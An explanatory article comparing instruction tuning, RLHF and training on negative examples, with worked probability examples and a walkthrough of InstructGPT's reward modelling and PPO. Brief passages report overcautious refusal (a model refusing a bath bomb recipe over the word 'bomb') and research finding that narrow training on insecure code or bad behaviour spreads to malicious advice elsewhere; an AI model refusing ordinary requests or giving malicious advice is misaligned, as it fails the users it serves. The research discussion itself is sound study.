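# Reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with instruction tuning, and the case for learning from bad examples

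## Demonstrations, comparisons and bad examples as training signals

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. In instruction tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. RLHF usually starts from an instruction-tuned model. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce answers that this network scores higher. Other methods train on answers that people or programs have marked as bad, sometimes without any good answers.

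### What a pretrained model does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how repeating this prediction, one token at a time, produces a complete response. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Most of the model's knowledge of language and the world comes from this stage, called pretraining.

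Pretraining does not favour useful replies over other plausible text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", even if it could answer correctly, because such questions often appear in lists (the example is from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They add that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at following instructions.

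Fine-tuning continues training the same network on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. It makes "The capital of France is Paris" more probable and the list of questions less probable. A small amount of training is often enough. The RLHF Book includes an exercise in which a model with one billion parameters trains on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 examples written by people. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and then stops. Such short training is very unlikely to have taught the model much geography. It probably changed which of its existing continuations the model produces.

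### Three signals and what they cost

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: A is good, B is acceptable and C is harmful. Before fine-tuning, the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so it produces the harmful answer half the time. Because the probabilities must add up to one, any probability that C loses must go to A, B or both. Training signals differ in how fully they determine where it goes.

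A demonstration is a response that someone has written or chosen as an example to imitate. Here it would be a copy of A. Training on it raises A's probability and lowers the combined probability of B and C, but the signal doesn't show which of those two is acceptable and which is harmful. A demonstration does supply every token of a good answer, even one that the model would almost never have produced by itself. Demonstrations are expensive because someone capable of doing the task has to do it. In *Lecture 7* of Stanford's course on natural language processing, Yang calls this expense the obvious limitation of instruction tuning, before turning to subtler ones.

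In a comparison, a person judges which of two responses to a prompt is better. The judgements "A over B" and "B over C" rank all three responses and so identify C as the worst, which the demonstration did not do. But each judgement carries at most one bit of information and does not show how much better one response is, so B might be nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. Comparisons are also limited to the responses available, so if neither the model nor a person writes A, comparing B with C will not reveal it.

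People tend to agree more on rankings than on scores, although scores would also show how far apart two outputs are. Yang's lecture gives the example of a news summary that describes an earthquake's minor property damage as "massive damage". Three judges might score it 4.1, 6.6 and 3.2 out of ten, but all would probably rank it below an accurate summary. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) likewise found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

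Comparisons can take little time and money to collect. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the average judgement took three to five seconds. They estimated that 5,000 judgements took about five hours and would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing. Comparing text takes longer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and their training set took thousands of labeller hours and a lot of the researchers' own time. Because of this expense, they could not collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their experiment does not show which signal is more useful per hour of human work. They argue for comparisons on tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or time to write.

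A negative example is a response labelled as one the model should not give, with or without a better one beside it. A label on C is a signal to lower C's probability, but it does not specify what should replace C. If C falls to zero while A and B keep their proportions, the model ends at 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so it still gives the merely acceptable answer more often than the good one. A model that always answered B would satisfy the label equally well. In this small example, B is the worst response left once C is gone, but a real model can produce a vast number of responses, many of them gibberish or harmful in some other way, and a label on one bad response does not rule out the others.

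Labelling an answer is easier than writing a good one, provided that the criterion is concrete. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response made up information or gave harmful advice, although they used these labels to evaluate models, not to train them. They also tried a general flag for "potentially harmful" responses but dropped it because labellers had to speculate too much about how somebody would eventually use the text. For mathematics or code, a program can often mark the answers at almost no cost per answer.

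### Policy, reward and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. When a language model is being trained, the policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A reward is a number that represents how good a response is, and training tries to raise the average reward of the responses the policy generates. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward, but an essay or a piece of advice has no score, so RLHF trains a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to give each response a number.

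Left to itself, this process would push all the probability towards whichever answer the reward model scores highest, rightly or wrongly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the earlier model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from it. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

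Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ ranges over the possible responses, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, weighted by how often the policy gives that response. If the probabilities haven't changed, every ratio is one and the divergence is zero.

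The reference policy gives answers A, B and C their starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A policy that drops C and keeps A and B in proportion doubles the probability of both, so its KL divergence from the reference is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A policy that always answers A raises that answer's probability fivefold, so its divergence is log 5, or about 1.61. By this measure, removing the harmful answer moves the model less than half as far as always giving the best answer. But KL divergence measures only how far a model has moved, not whether it has improved, so a policy that always gives the harmful answer C, doubling its probability from 0.5 to 1, also has a divergence of log 2.

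Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single response, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems for tasks that people can judge but cannot demonstrate, such as moving a robot with a very non-human body. On eight simulated robot tasks, their method used 700 human comparisons and performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, though each result with human judges came from a single run. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A year later, *Reward learning from human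 preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons. The agent first imitated expert play, which can bring it to about the expert's level, and then improved further by training against a learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had been trained only to imitate. Some of the advantage over human summaries came from the trained models writing longer ones; controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points.

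Instruction tuning developed alongside this work and used no comparisons. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 public datasets as instructions, fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on types of task it had not trained on. The model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw worked examples in the prompt. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported similar results for T0, which often outperformed models many times its size. However, public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues found that these two made up about 18% of what people asked of OpenAI's models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT combined the two approaches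 in 2022. OpenAI had labellers write demonstrations for the kinds of prompt customers sent, fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, and then applied RLHF. Labellers preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations.

### RLHF in current training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents supervised fine-tuning (SFT, the training step in instruction tuning), reward modelling and policy optimisation as the standard RLHF pipeline. It notes, however, that companies seldom run the pipeline just once from start to finish, and that they keep updating the preference data, reward models and test prompts as the product develops.

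The larger change since InstructGPT is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The checker supplies the reward, so nobody has to compare responses. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. It describes RLHF as a method for open-ended prompts, along with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that developers working on reasoning and software agents often skip preference training.

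Instruction tuning is hard to skip because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. If answer A starts with a probability of zero, rewarding it has no effect. The guide describes a model that was supposed to learn to search but wrote malformed queries. Every attempt failed the same format check, so the reward stayed flat. Once SFT had taught the model the format, the same reward began to work.

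The largest companies disclose more about what data they train on than about how they use it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data among the model's post-training data. Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, and directs post-training towards the values in a written constitution, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions experienced professionals who create examples of real knowledge work, as well as other AI models that may generate examples for instruction following. People therefore still write demonstrations and state preferences for frontier models, but these documents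 do not specify whether the preferences train a reward model, feed a method like DPO or serve some other purpose.

Training methods are easier to see in open models, where RLHF in the strict sense has become less common. According to Yang's lecture, almost all of them use DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps a stage it calls RLHF but uses no newly collected human judgements for it. It takes prompts from a public preference dataset without training on that dataset's human choices, and uses an existing open reward model to score the policy's answers. Any human judgement in that stage comes indirectly, from the data used to train the reward model.

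RLHF is still a baseline for requests that no program can check, which include most advice, most writing and many decisions about when to refuse. Alternatives that need less compute are also derived from it. DPO, for example, starts from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and uses algebra to remove the reward model. For mathematics and code, where a program can check answers, any replacement for RLHF has to compete with reinforcement learning that already works without human comparisons.

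## How instruction tuning works and what demonstrations cannot teach

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining on different text. Developers format each example as a conversation, with special tokens marking where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, and train the model to predict the reply token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the negative log-probability of the response:

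$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the response tokens before position $t$. The loss is zero when the model assigns the whole response a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. The sum normally leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions.

### One training step

At each position the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of the loss on the logit $z_v$ of token $v$ is simple:

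$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$$

The last term is one for the demonstrated token and zero for the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient. The demonstrated token's logit therefore rises by the step size times one minus its probability, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability.

The three answers from the earlier example can stand in for three tokens. One step of size 1 on a demonstration of A has this effect:

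| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 |
| B (acceptable) | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 |
| C (harmful) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |

C's probability falls the most, but only because it started highest. If B had started at 0.50 and C at 0.30, the same step would have lowered B, the acceptable answer, more than C, the harmful one. SFT lowers the probability of every answer the demonstrator didn't write, whether good or bad.

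In a real network, the step changes parameters that all prompts share, so training on one request also alters the answers to others. This is how a few thousand examples can teach a model to answer requests that none of them contain. It also means a developer can't confine the effects of any example to its own prompt, including examples with false or bad answers.

The method's main strengths are that it is simple, stable and needs little computing power. It uses one network and a fixed dataset, and the model generates nothing during training. Every token of the demonstration supplies a target. In reinforcement learning, a whole answer may receive a single score, which does not show which parts were good (Goldberg, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). To preserve what the model learned in pretraining, developers usually make the learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller than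 it was then. The RLHF Book gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model whose peak rate fell from 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 in SFT.

### Where demonstrations come from

Public task collections are the cheapest source of demonstrations. Yang describes one, Super-NaturalInstructions, which has more than 1,600 tasks and three million examples, but such collections contain few open-ended requests. Human writers can answer realistic requests, but they cost more. Soon after ChatGPT's release, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results available.

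Most instruction-tuning data now comes from other language models. An early case was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by a language model. According to the RLHF Book, large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks.

The choice of teacher model matters, and training loss does not reliably indicate which teacher is better. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1-0528 with models fine-tuned on reasoning by gpt-oss-120b. The models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning had a much lower training loss but scored worse on reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek's solutions often branched into alternative approaches, while those of gpt-oss-120b moved more directly to a conclusion. Filtering out the solutions that branched most raised the average score on five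 benchmarks by 3.6%. A low loss means that the student model copies its teacher closely, which helps only if the teacher's way of reasoning suits the student.

### How much data is enough

*LIMA* (2023) is the best-known case for using very little data. It fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In a study, people judged the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, according to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024). *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. It also acknowledged that such examples take a lot of mental effort to create, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

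Later work supported the hypothesis but did not settle it. Researchers adapted models by changing only a few parameters, or with a good prompt alone. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that these results measure different things, and that the hypothesis was hard to test because "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never defined. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that showing a shallow method can align a model to some degree does not show how much of alignment is shallow.

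*LIMO* (2025) applied the idea to competition mathematics, arguing that a small set of well-chosen solutions can draw out reasoning ability the model already has. But more data can still help. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), about 16,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 54.2 to 69.4, and the model kept improving with more data. The RLHF Book likewise says that small, focused datasets can work well for chat that doesn't require harder skills such as mathematics or code, and suggests around a million prompts as a foundation for RLHF and the rest of post-training. A thousand examples seem to be enough to teach a strong model to behave like an assistant, but not to reach its best performance.

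### What imitation leaves out

During SFT the model sees good answers but never its own, so nothing in the data corrects the mistakes it tends to make. Suppose every demonstrated refusal involves a question about bombs. The model may learn to refuse dangerous requests, or to refuse anything containing the word "bomb", including a request for a bath bomb recipe, because the demonstrations fit both rules equally well. A writer who anticipated the problem could add a bath-bomb example, but someone who saw the model's wrong refusal could simply mark it as wrong. Goldberg argues more generally, from learning theory, that a teacher who only supplies examples can mislead a learner by leaving some out, whereas a learner that can propose answers and have them rejected is much harder to mislead.

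The loss also treats all departures from the demonstration alike. Yang gives the example "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". If the model puts too little probability on "fantasy", the loss is the same whether the rest goes to "adventure", which is nearly right, or to "musical", which is wrong.

Mistakes can also compound. In training, the model predicts each token after correct text written by someone else, but in use it continues from its own text, errors included. Suppose it slips with a probability of 1% at each token and, in the worst case, gets every later token wrong after a slip. It will then produce on average about two wrong tokens in a 20-token answer and about seven in a 40-token answer, so the errors grow roughly with the square of the length. If it recovered immediately after each slip, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. Robotics researchers reduce the problem by letting the trained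 policy act and asking an expert for the right action in the situations it reaches. Language models often recover from a slip, so the worst case overstates the problem for them, and researchers don't agree on how much of their repetition or made-up claims comes from this mismatch.

Many requests have more than one good answer. Two writers asked for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper (another of Yang's examples) would write almost no sentences in common, and training on one story lowers the probability of the other, as it did with answer B. Goldberg found this argument against supervised training intuitive but not very convincing, because such training works well in practice. Several demonstrations per prompt would also ease the problem, but would require several times as much writing.

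### Facts the model does not know

A correct demonstration can still teach a bad habit, as John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk. In the example that The Decoder reports, the training data pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model learned this in pretraining, the example strengthens its habit of recalling what it knows. If it did not, training rewards it for giving a title it had no basis for choosing. According to Goldberg, the model may then memorise this one pair, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise and learn to make up answers.

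The person writing the demonstration can't easily avoid this, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. For the same reason, some added examples of "I don't know" will teach the model to withhold things it does know. Copying another model's answers causes both problems, because the two models know different facts. A reader replied to Goldberg that InstructGPT's SFT models had invented facts less often than its RLHF models, and asked for direct evidence.

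In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, a large set of factual questions. They used ten different sets of worked examples and sampled extra answers for each. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

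The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped when performance on separate development questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. After 50 passes the model had memorised them, and the damage was large. With only unknown facts in the training set, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at the end, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the original model had answered reliably.

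This failure differs slightly from the one Schulman described, in which the model guesses about things it never knew. Much of the damage here was to facts it had known. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in smaller open models, finding a drop of about 15 percentage points. To find the cause, they then taught a model the countries of made-up places. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers. If the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both sets should have been about equally harmful. A million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, but a million identifiers lowered it by no more than four. New facts seem to have interfered with stored facts about similar things.

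Kaplan and colleagues reduced the original 15-point drop to about two points by penalising the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a lightly trained earlier copy, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The penalty is a KL divergence, much like the one in RLHF. It also worked on 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, cutting the fall in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

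None of this rules out the habit of guessing that Schulman described, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer beforehand. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's false answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses it saw for unfamiliar training examples. Changing those responses to "I don't know" can therefore change how the model responds to unfamiliar questions. Both mechanisms probably contribute to false answers.

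Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to remove the cause from real instruction data. They split each demonstrated response into individual claims, asked the base model several questions about each claim, and had another model rewrite the response without the claims the base model could not recall consistently. About 79% of the factual claims remained. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rewritten responses and asked it for short biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56% of the model's claims, compared with 36% after ordinary SFT.

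Much of that improvement came from answering less. The model refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with four before, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the share of known claims. Supported claims made up 39.1% of the output when none of the factual claims in training were known, 39.5% when half were, and 51.8% when all were. Partial cleaning had almost no effect in this test, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a large dataset with little work. A simpler approach, using the base model's own answers as demonstrations, did not help either, presumably because those answers also contain errors.

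### Bad examples as labelled text

The SFT loss raises the probability of whatever text it covers, and no term in it lowers the probability of bad answers. Developers often have plenty of bad answers, but there is reason to doubt that adding them to the training text, with labels saying what is wrong, teaches a model to avoid them. If the text is a warning followed by insecure code, training makes the warning more probable and makes the code more probable after the warning.

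In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some training sets presented code with security holes as correct, and others wrapped it in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked the models for ordinary functions, such as database queries, and counted insecure answers. Before this training, the model gave insecure answers 16.7% of the time. Training on the code without warnings raised the rate to 83.3%, and training on it with warnings raised it to 76.7%. The model trained with warnings also repeated the warning in every output. Training on prose that described the security holes without showing code raised the rate only to 33.3%.

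The study is small. The rates of insecure answers for the untrained model and for each training set are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests Enkhbayar counted about 30 outputs in each case. A sample of that size can't establish that warnings make no difference. But the rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is large, and the repeated warnings suggest the model learned the warning and the code as one pattern.

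Labels have worked better when developers also use them to request good answers. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, turned human comparisons into texts containing a question, the worse answer labelled "Bad", and the better answer labelled "Good". They excluded the labels from the loss, and added "Good" to the prompt when they used the model. Human judges preferred its summaries 44% of the time and those of a model trained with ordinary SFT 28% of the time, and the rest were ties. Against a model trained on one labelled answer at a time, the figures were 42% and 30%, so training on both answers together probably helped. The method also beat the researchers' own version of RLHF, by 45% to 31%.

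These results are compatible with Enkhbayar's. Liu and colleagues taught the model which kind of answer follows each label, then put the good label in the prompt. Enkhbayar's prompts had no label to steer the model away from the insecure code, and the model wrote the warning itself. A model trained on such labels can still write bad answers, so someone who put "Bad" in the prompt might well get one.

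Where the label is placed may also matter. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program developed inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt to explicitly request the undesired behaviour. When the model is later used with normal prompts, it shows less of that behaviour and keeps most of the desired skills. A likely explanation is that the model comes to associate the behaviour with the request.

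Wrong reasoning is a special case, because a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes how some researchers have a stronger model correct such solutions before training on them, while others mark them with a prefix. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems, separated them by whether the final answer matched the reference, and fine-tuned other models on one group or the other as ordinary demonstrations, without correcting or marking the wrong ones.

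A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5% in mathematics whether it was trained on wrong or correct solutions. On general reasoning tests, it scored 66.2% after training on wrong solutions and 51.4% after training on correct ones. Four other models showed the same pattern, with gaps of about 10 to 14 points on general reasoning. Tian and colleagues attribute the gaps to the greater variety of the wrong solutions, which they say slowed overfitting and led the models to explore more possibilities as they reasoned.

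The paper's error analysis complicates the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the mistakes and put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions under "Evaluation System", a category whose name suggests faults in the marking. If that is what it means, about 71% of the "wrong" solutions may have been sound. That wouldn't explain why training on them worked better than training on solutions marked correct, but it would make the experiment a weak test of learning from bad reasoning. When the training questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only 23% of the wrong solutions fell into this category. In that case, the advantage of training on wrong solutions ranged from about four points to slightly below zero on mathematics, which was now the unfamiliar subject.

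Training a model to imitate harmful answers is riskier than training it to imitate failed calculations. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports research by Jan Betley and colleagues suggesting that a model trained to behave badly on one narrow task can also behave badly on unrelated ones, for example by giving malicious advice. To use harmful answers as examples of what to avoid, developers need either a prompt that ties the behaviour to an explicit request or a training loss that makes the answers less likely.

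## How InstructGPT learned from human comparisons

RLHF provides a loss that can make a bad answer less likely without first training the model to imitate it. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train InstructGPT in three stages. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, trained a reward model on people's rankings of model responses, and then used reinforcement learning to move the fine-tuned model towards responses with higher reward-model scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had already used this method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to change GPT-2's writing style, and Stiennon and colleagues had used it for summaries.

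### Labellers and prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write demonstrations and rank responses. Applicants took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average grade of about six out of seven for the replies.

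Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned an early InstructGPT model on this data and offered it in the Playground, its web page for trying out models, where users then supplied many more prompts. The researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another one, took at most about 200 from each user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. Each stage had its own set of prompts:

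| Stage | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write a response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

The number of SFT training prompts is higher than the number of separate instructions people wrote, because the researchers built several prompts from one instruction by attaching different worked examples. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

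When labellers ranked responses for training, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A useful answer to a harmful request could therefore rank above a refusal in the training data, and a reward model that predicted the rankings correctly would reproduce that order.

The SFT stage worked as the previous section described. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, normally a sign of overfitting, but human ratings and reward model scores kept improving with further passes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained their SFT baselines for 16 passes and used the reward model to choose among them. They started the reinforcement learning from separate models, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

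### From rankings to scores

For each prompt in the second stage, a labeller saw between four and nine responses, most from SFT models and some from models already trained with PPO. The labeller rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. The reward model's loss uses only the ranking. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier shown labellers four responses at a time, to get more data from each prompt they read, but asked them only to pick the best.

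A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the researchers discarded.

To turn comparisons into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

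$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. The odds that the person prefers A are $e^{r_A - r_B}$ to one, so the difference between the scores is the logarithm of those odds. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

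Training looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where θ stands for the reward model's parameters. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with four.

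Suppose the reward model currently gives the good answer A a score of 1, the acceptable answer B 0.5 and the harmful answer C −1. It predicts that a labeller will prefer A to B with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62. The loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47, if the labeller chooses A, and 0.97 if the labeller chooses B. Either way, training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, in proportion to the probability the reward model had given to the opposite choice. With a step size of 1, and scores that can move freely, choosing A changes the scores to 1.38 and 0.12, and the predicted probability rises to 0.78. Choosing A over C would change the scores much less, because the reward model already gave that result a probability of 0.88.

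Adding 10 to all three scores would leave these probabilities unchanged, because only differences enter the formula. The comparisons therefore can't establish where zero lies. They also can't establish how scores on different prompts relate, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under RLHF's objective. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, but a positive score still doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. The size of a difference does matter, since doubling the gap between A and B from 0.5 to 1 would raise the predicted probability from 0.62 to 0.73.

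In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also meant the network had to process each response only once.

The researchers built the reward model from a six-billion-parameter GPT-3 model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They used this same reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was about 29 times its size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have needed far more computing power.

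Bradley–Terry is an assumption about how people choose, and the data may not satisfy it. If the odds are 1.65 to one for A over B and 4.48 to one for B over C, then under the model the odds for A over C must be the product of the two, 7.39 to one. The model also implies that people almost never choose the worse of two very unequal responses, though they sometimes do so by mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, but InstructGPT's loss does not include this adjustment. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) question why a model developed for matching players in games should suit language models, where people compare only a small share of the possible pairs. But they also derive a convergence rate for neural reward models based on Bradley–Terry, which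 gives their use some theoretical support.

### Optimising the policy with PPO

In the third stage, people label nothing. Training maximises this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The first term is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, averaged over customer prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$ and responses $y$ that the policy generates. The KL penalty uses the SFT model as its reference. The second term is next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added this term to limit the loss of other abilities. They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

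Most reinforcement learning involves a long series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that RLHF usually lacks this feature. The policy writes one response to a prompt from a dataset, the response gets one reward, and the next prompt does not depend on it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, implementations usually add the reward model's score at the last token of the response and spread the KL penalty over all the tokens.

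PPO has no correct tokens to train on, as SFT does, so it compares each response's reward with the reward the policy could have expected. Another network, the value network, estimates the expected reward from the prompt and the text so far, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO makes a response's tokens more probable if the response does better than expected and less probable if it does worse. Ouyang and colleagues started the value network as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had found it important to keep this network separate from the policy, because early updates to the value network could otherwise damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

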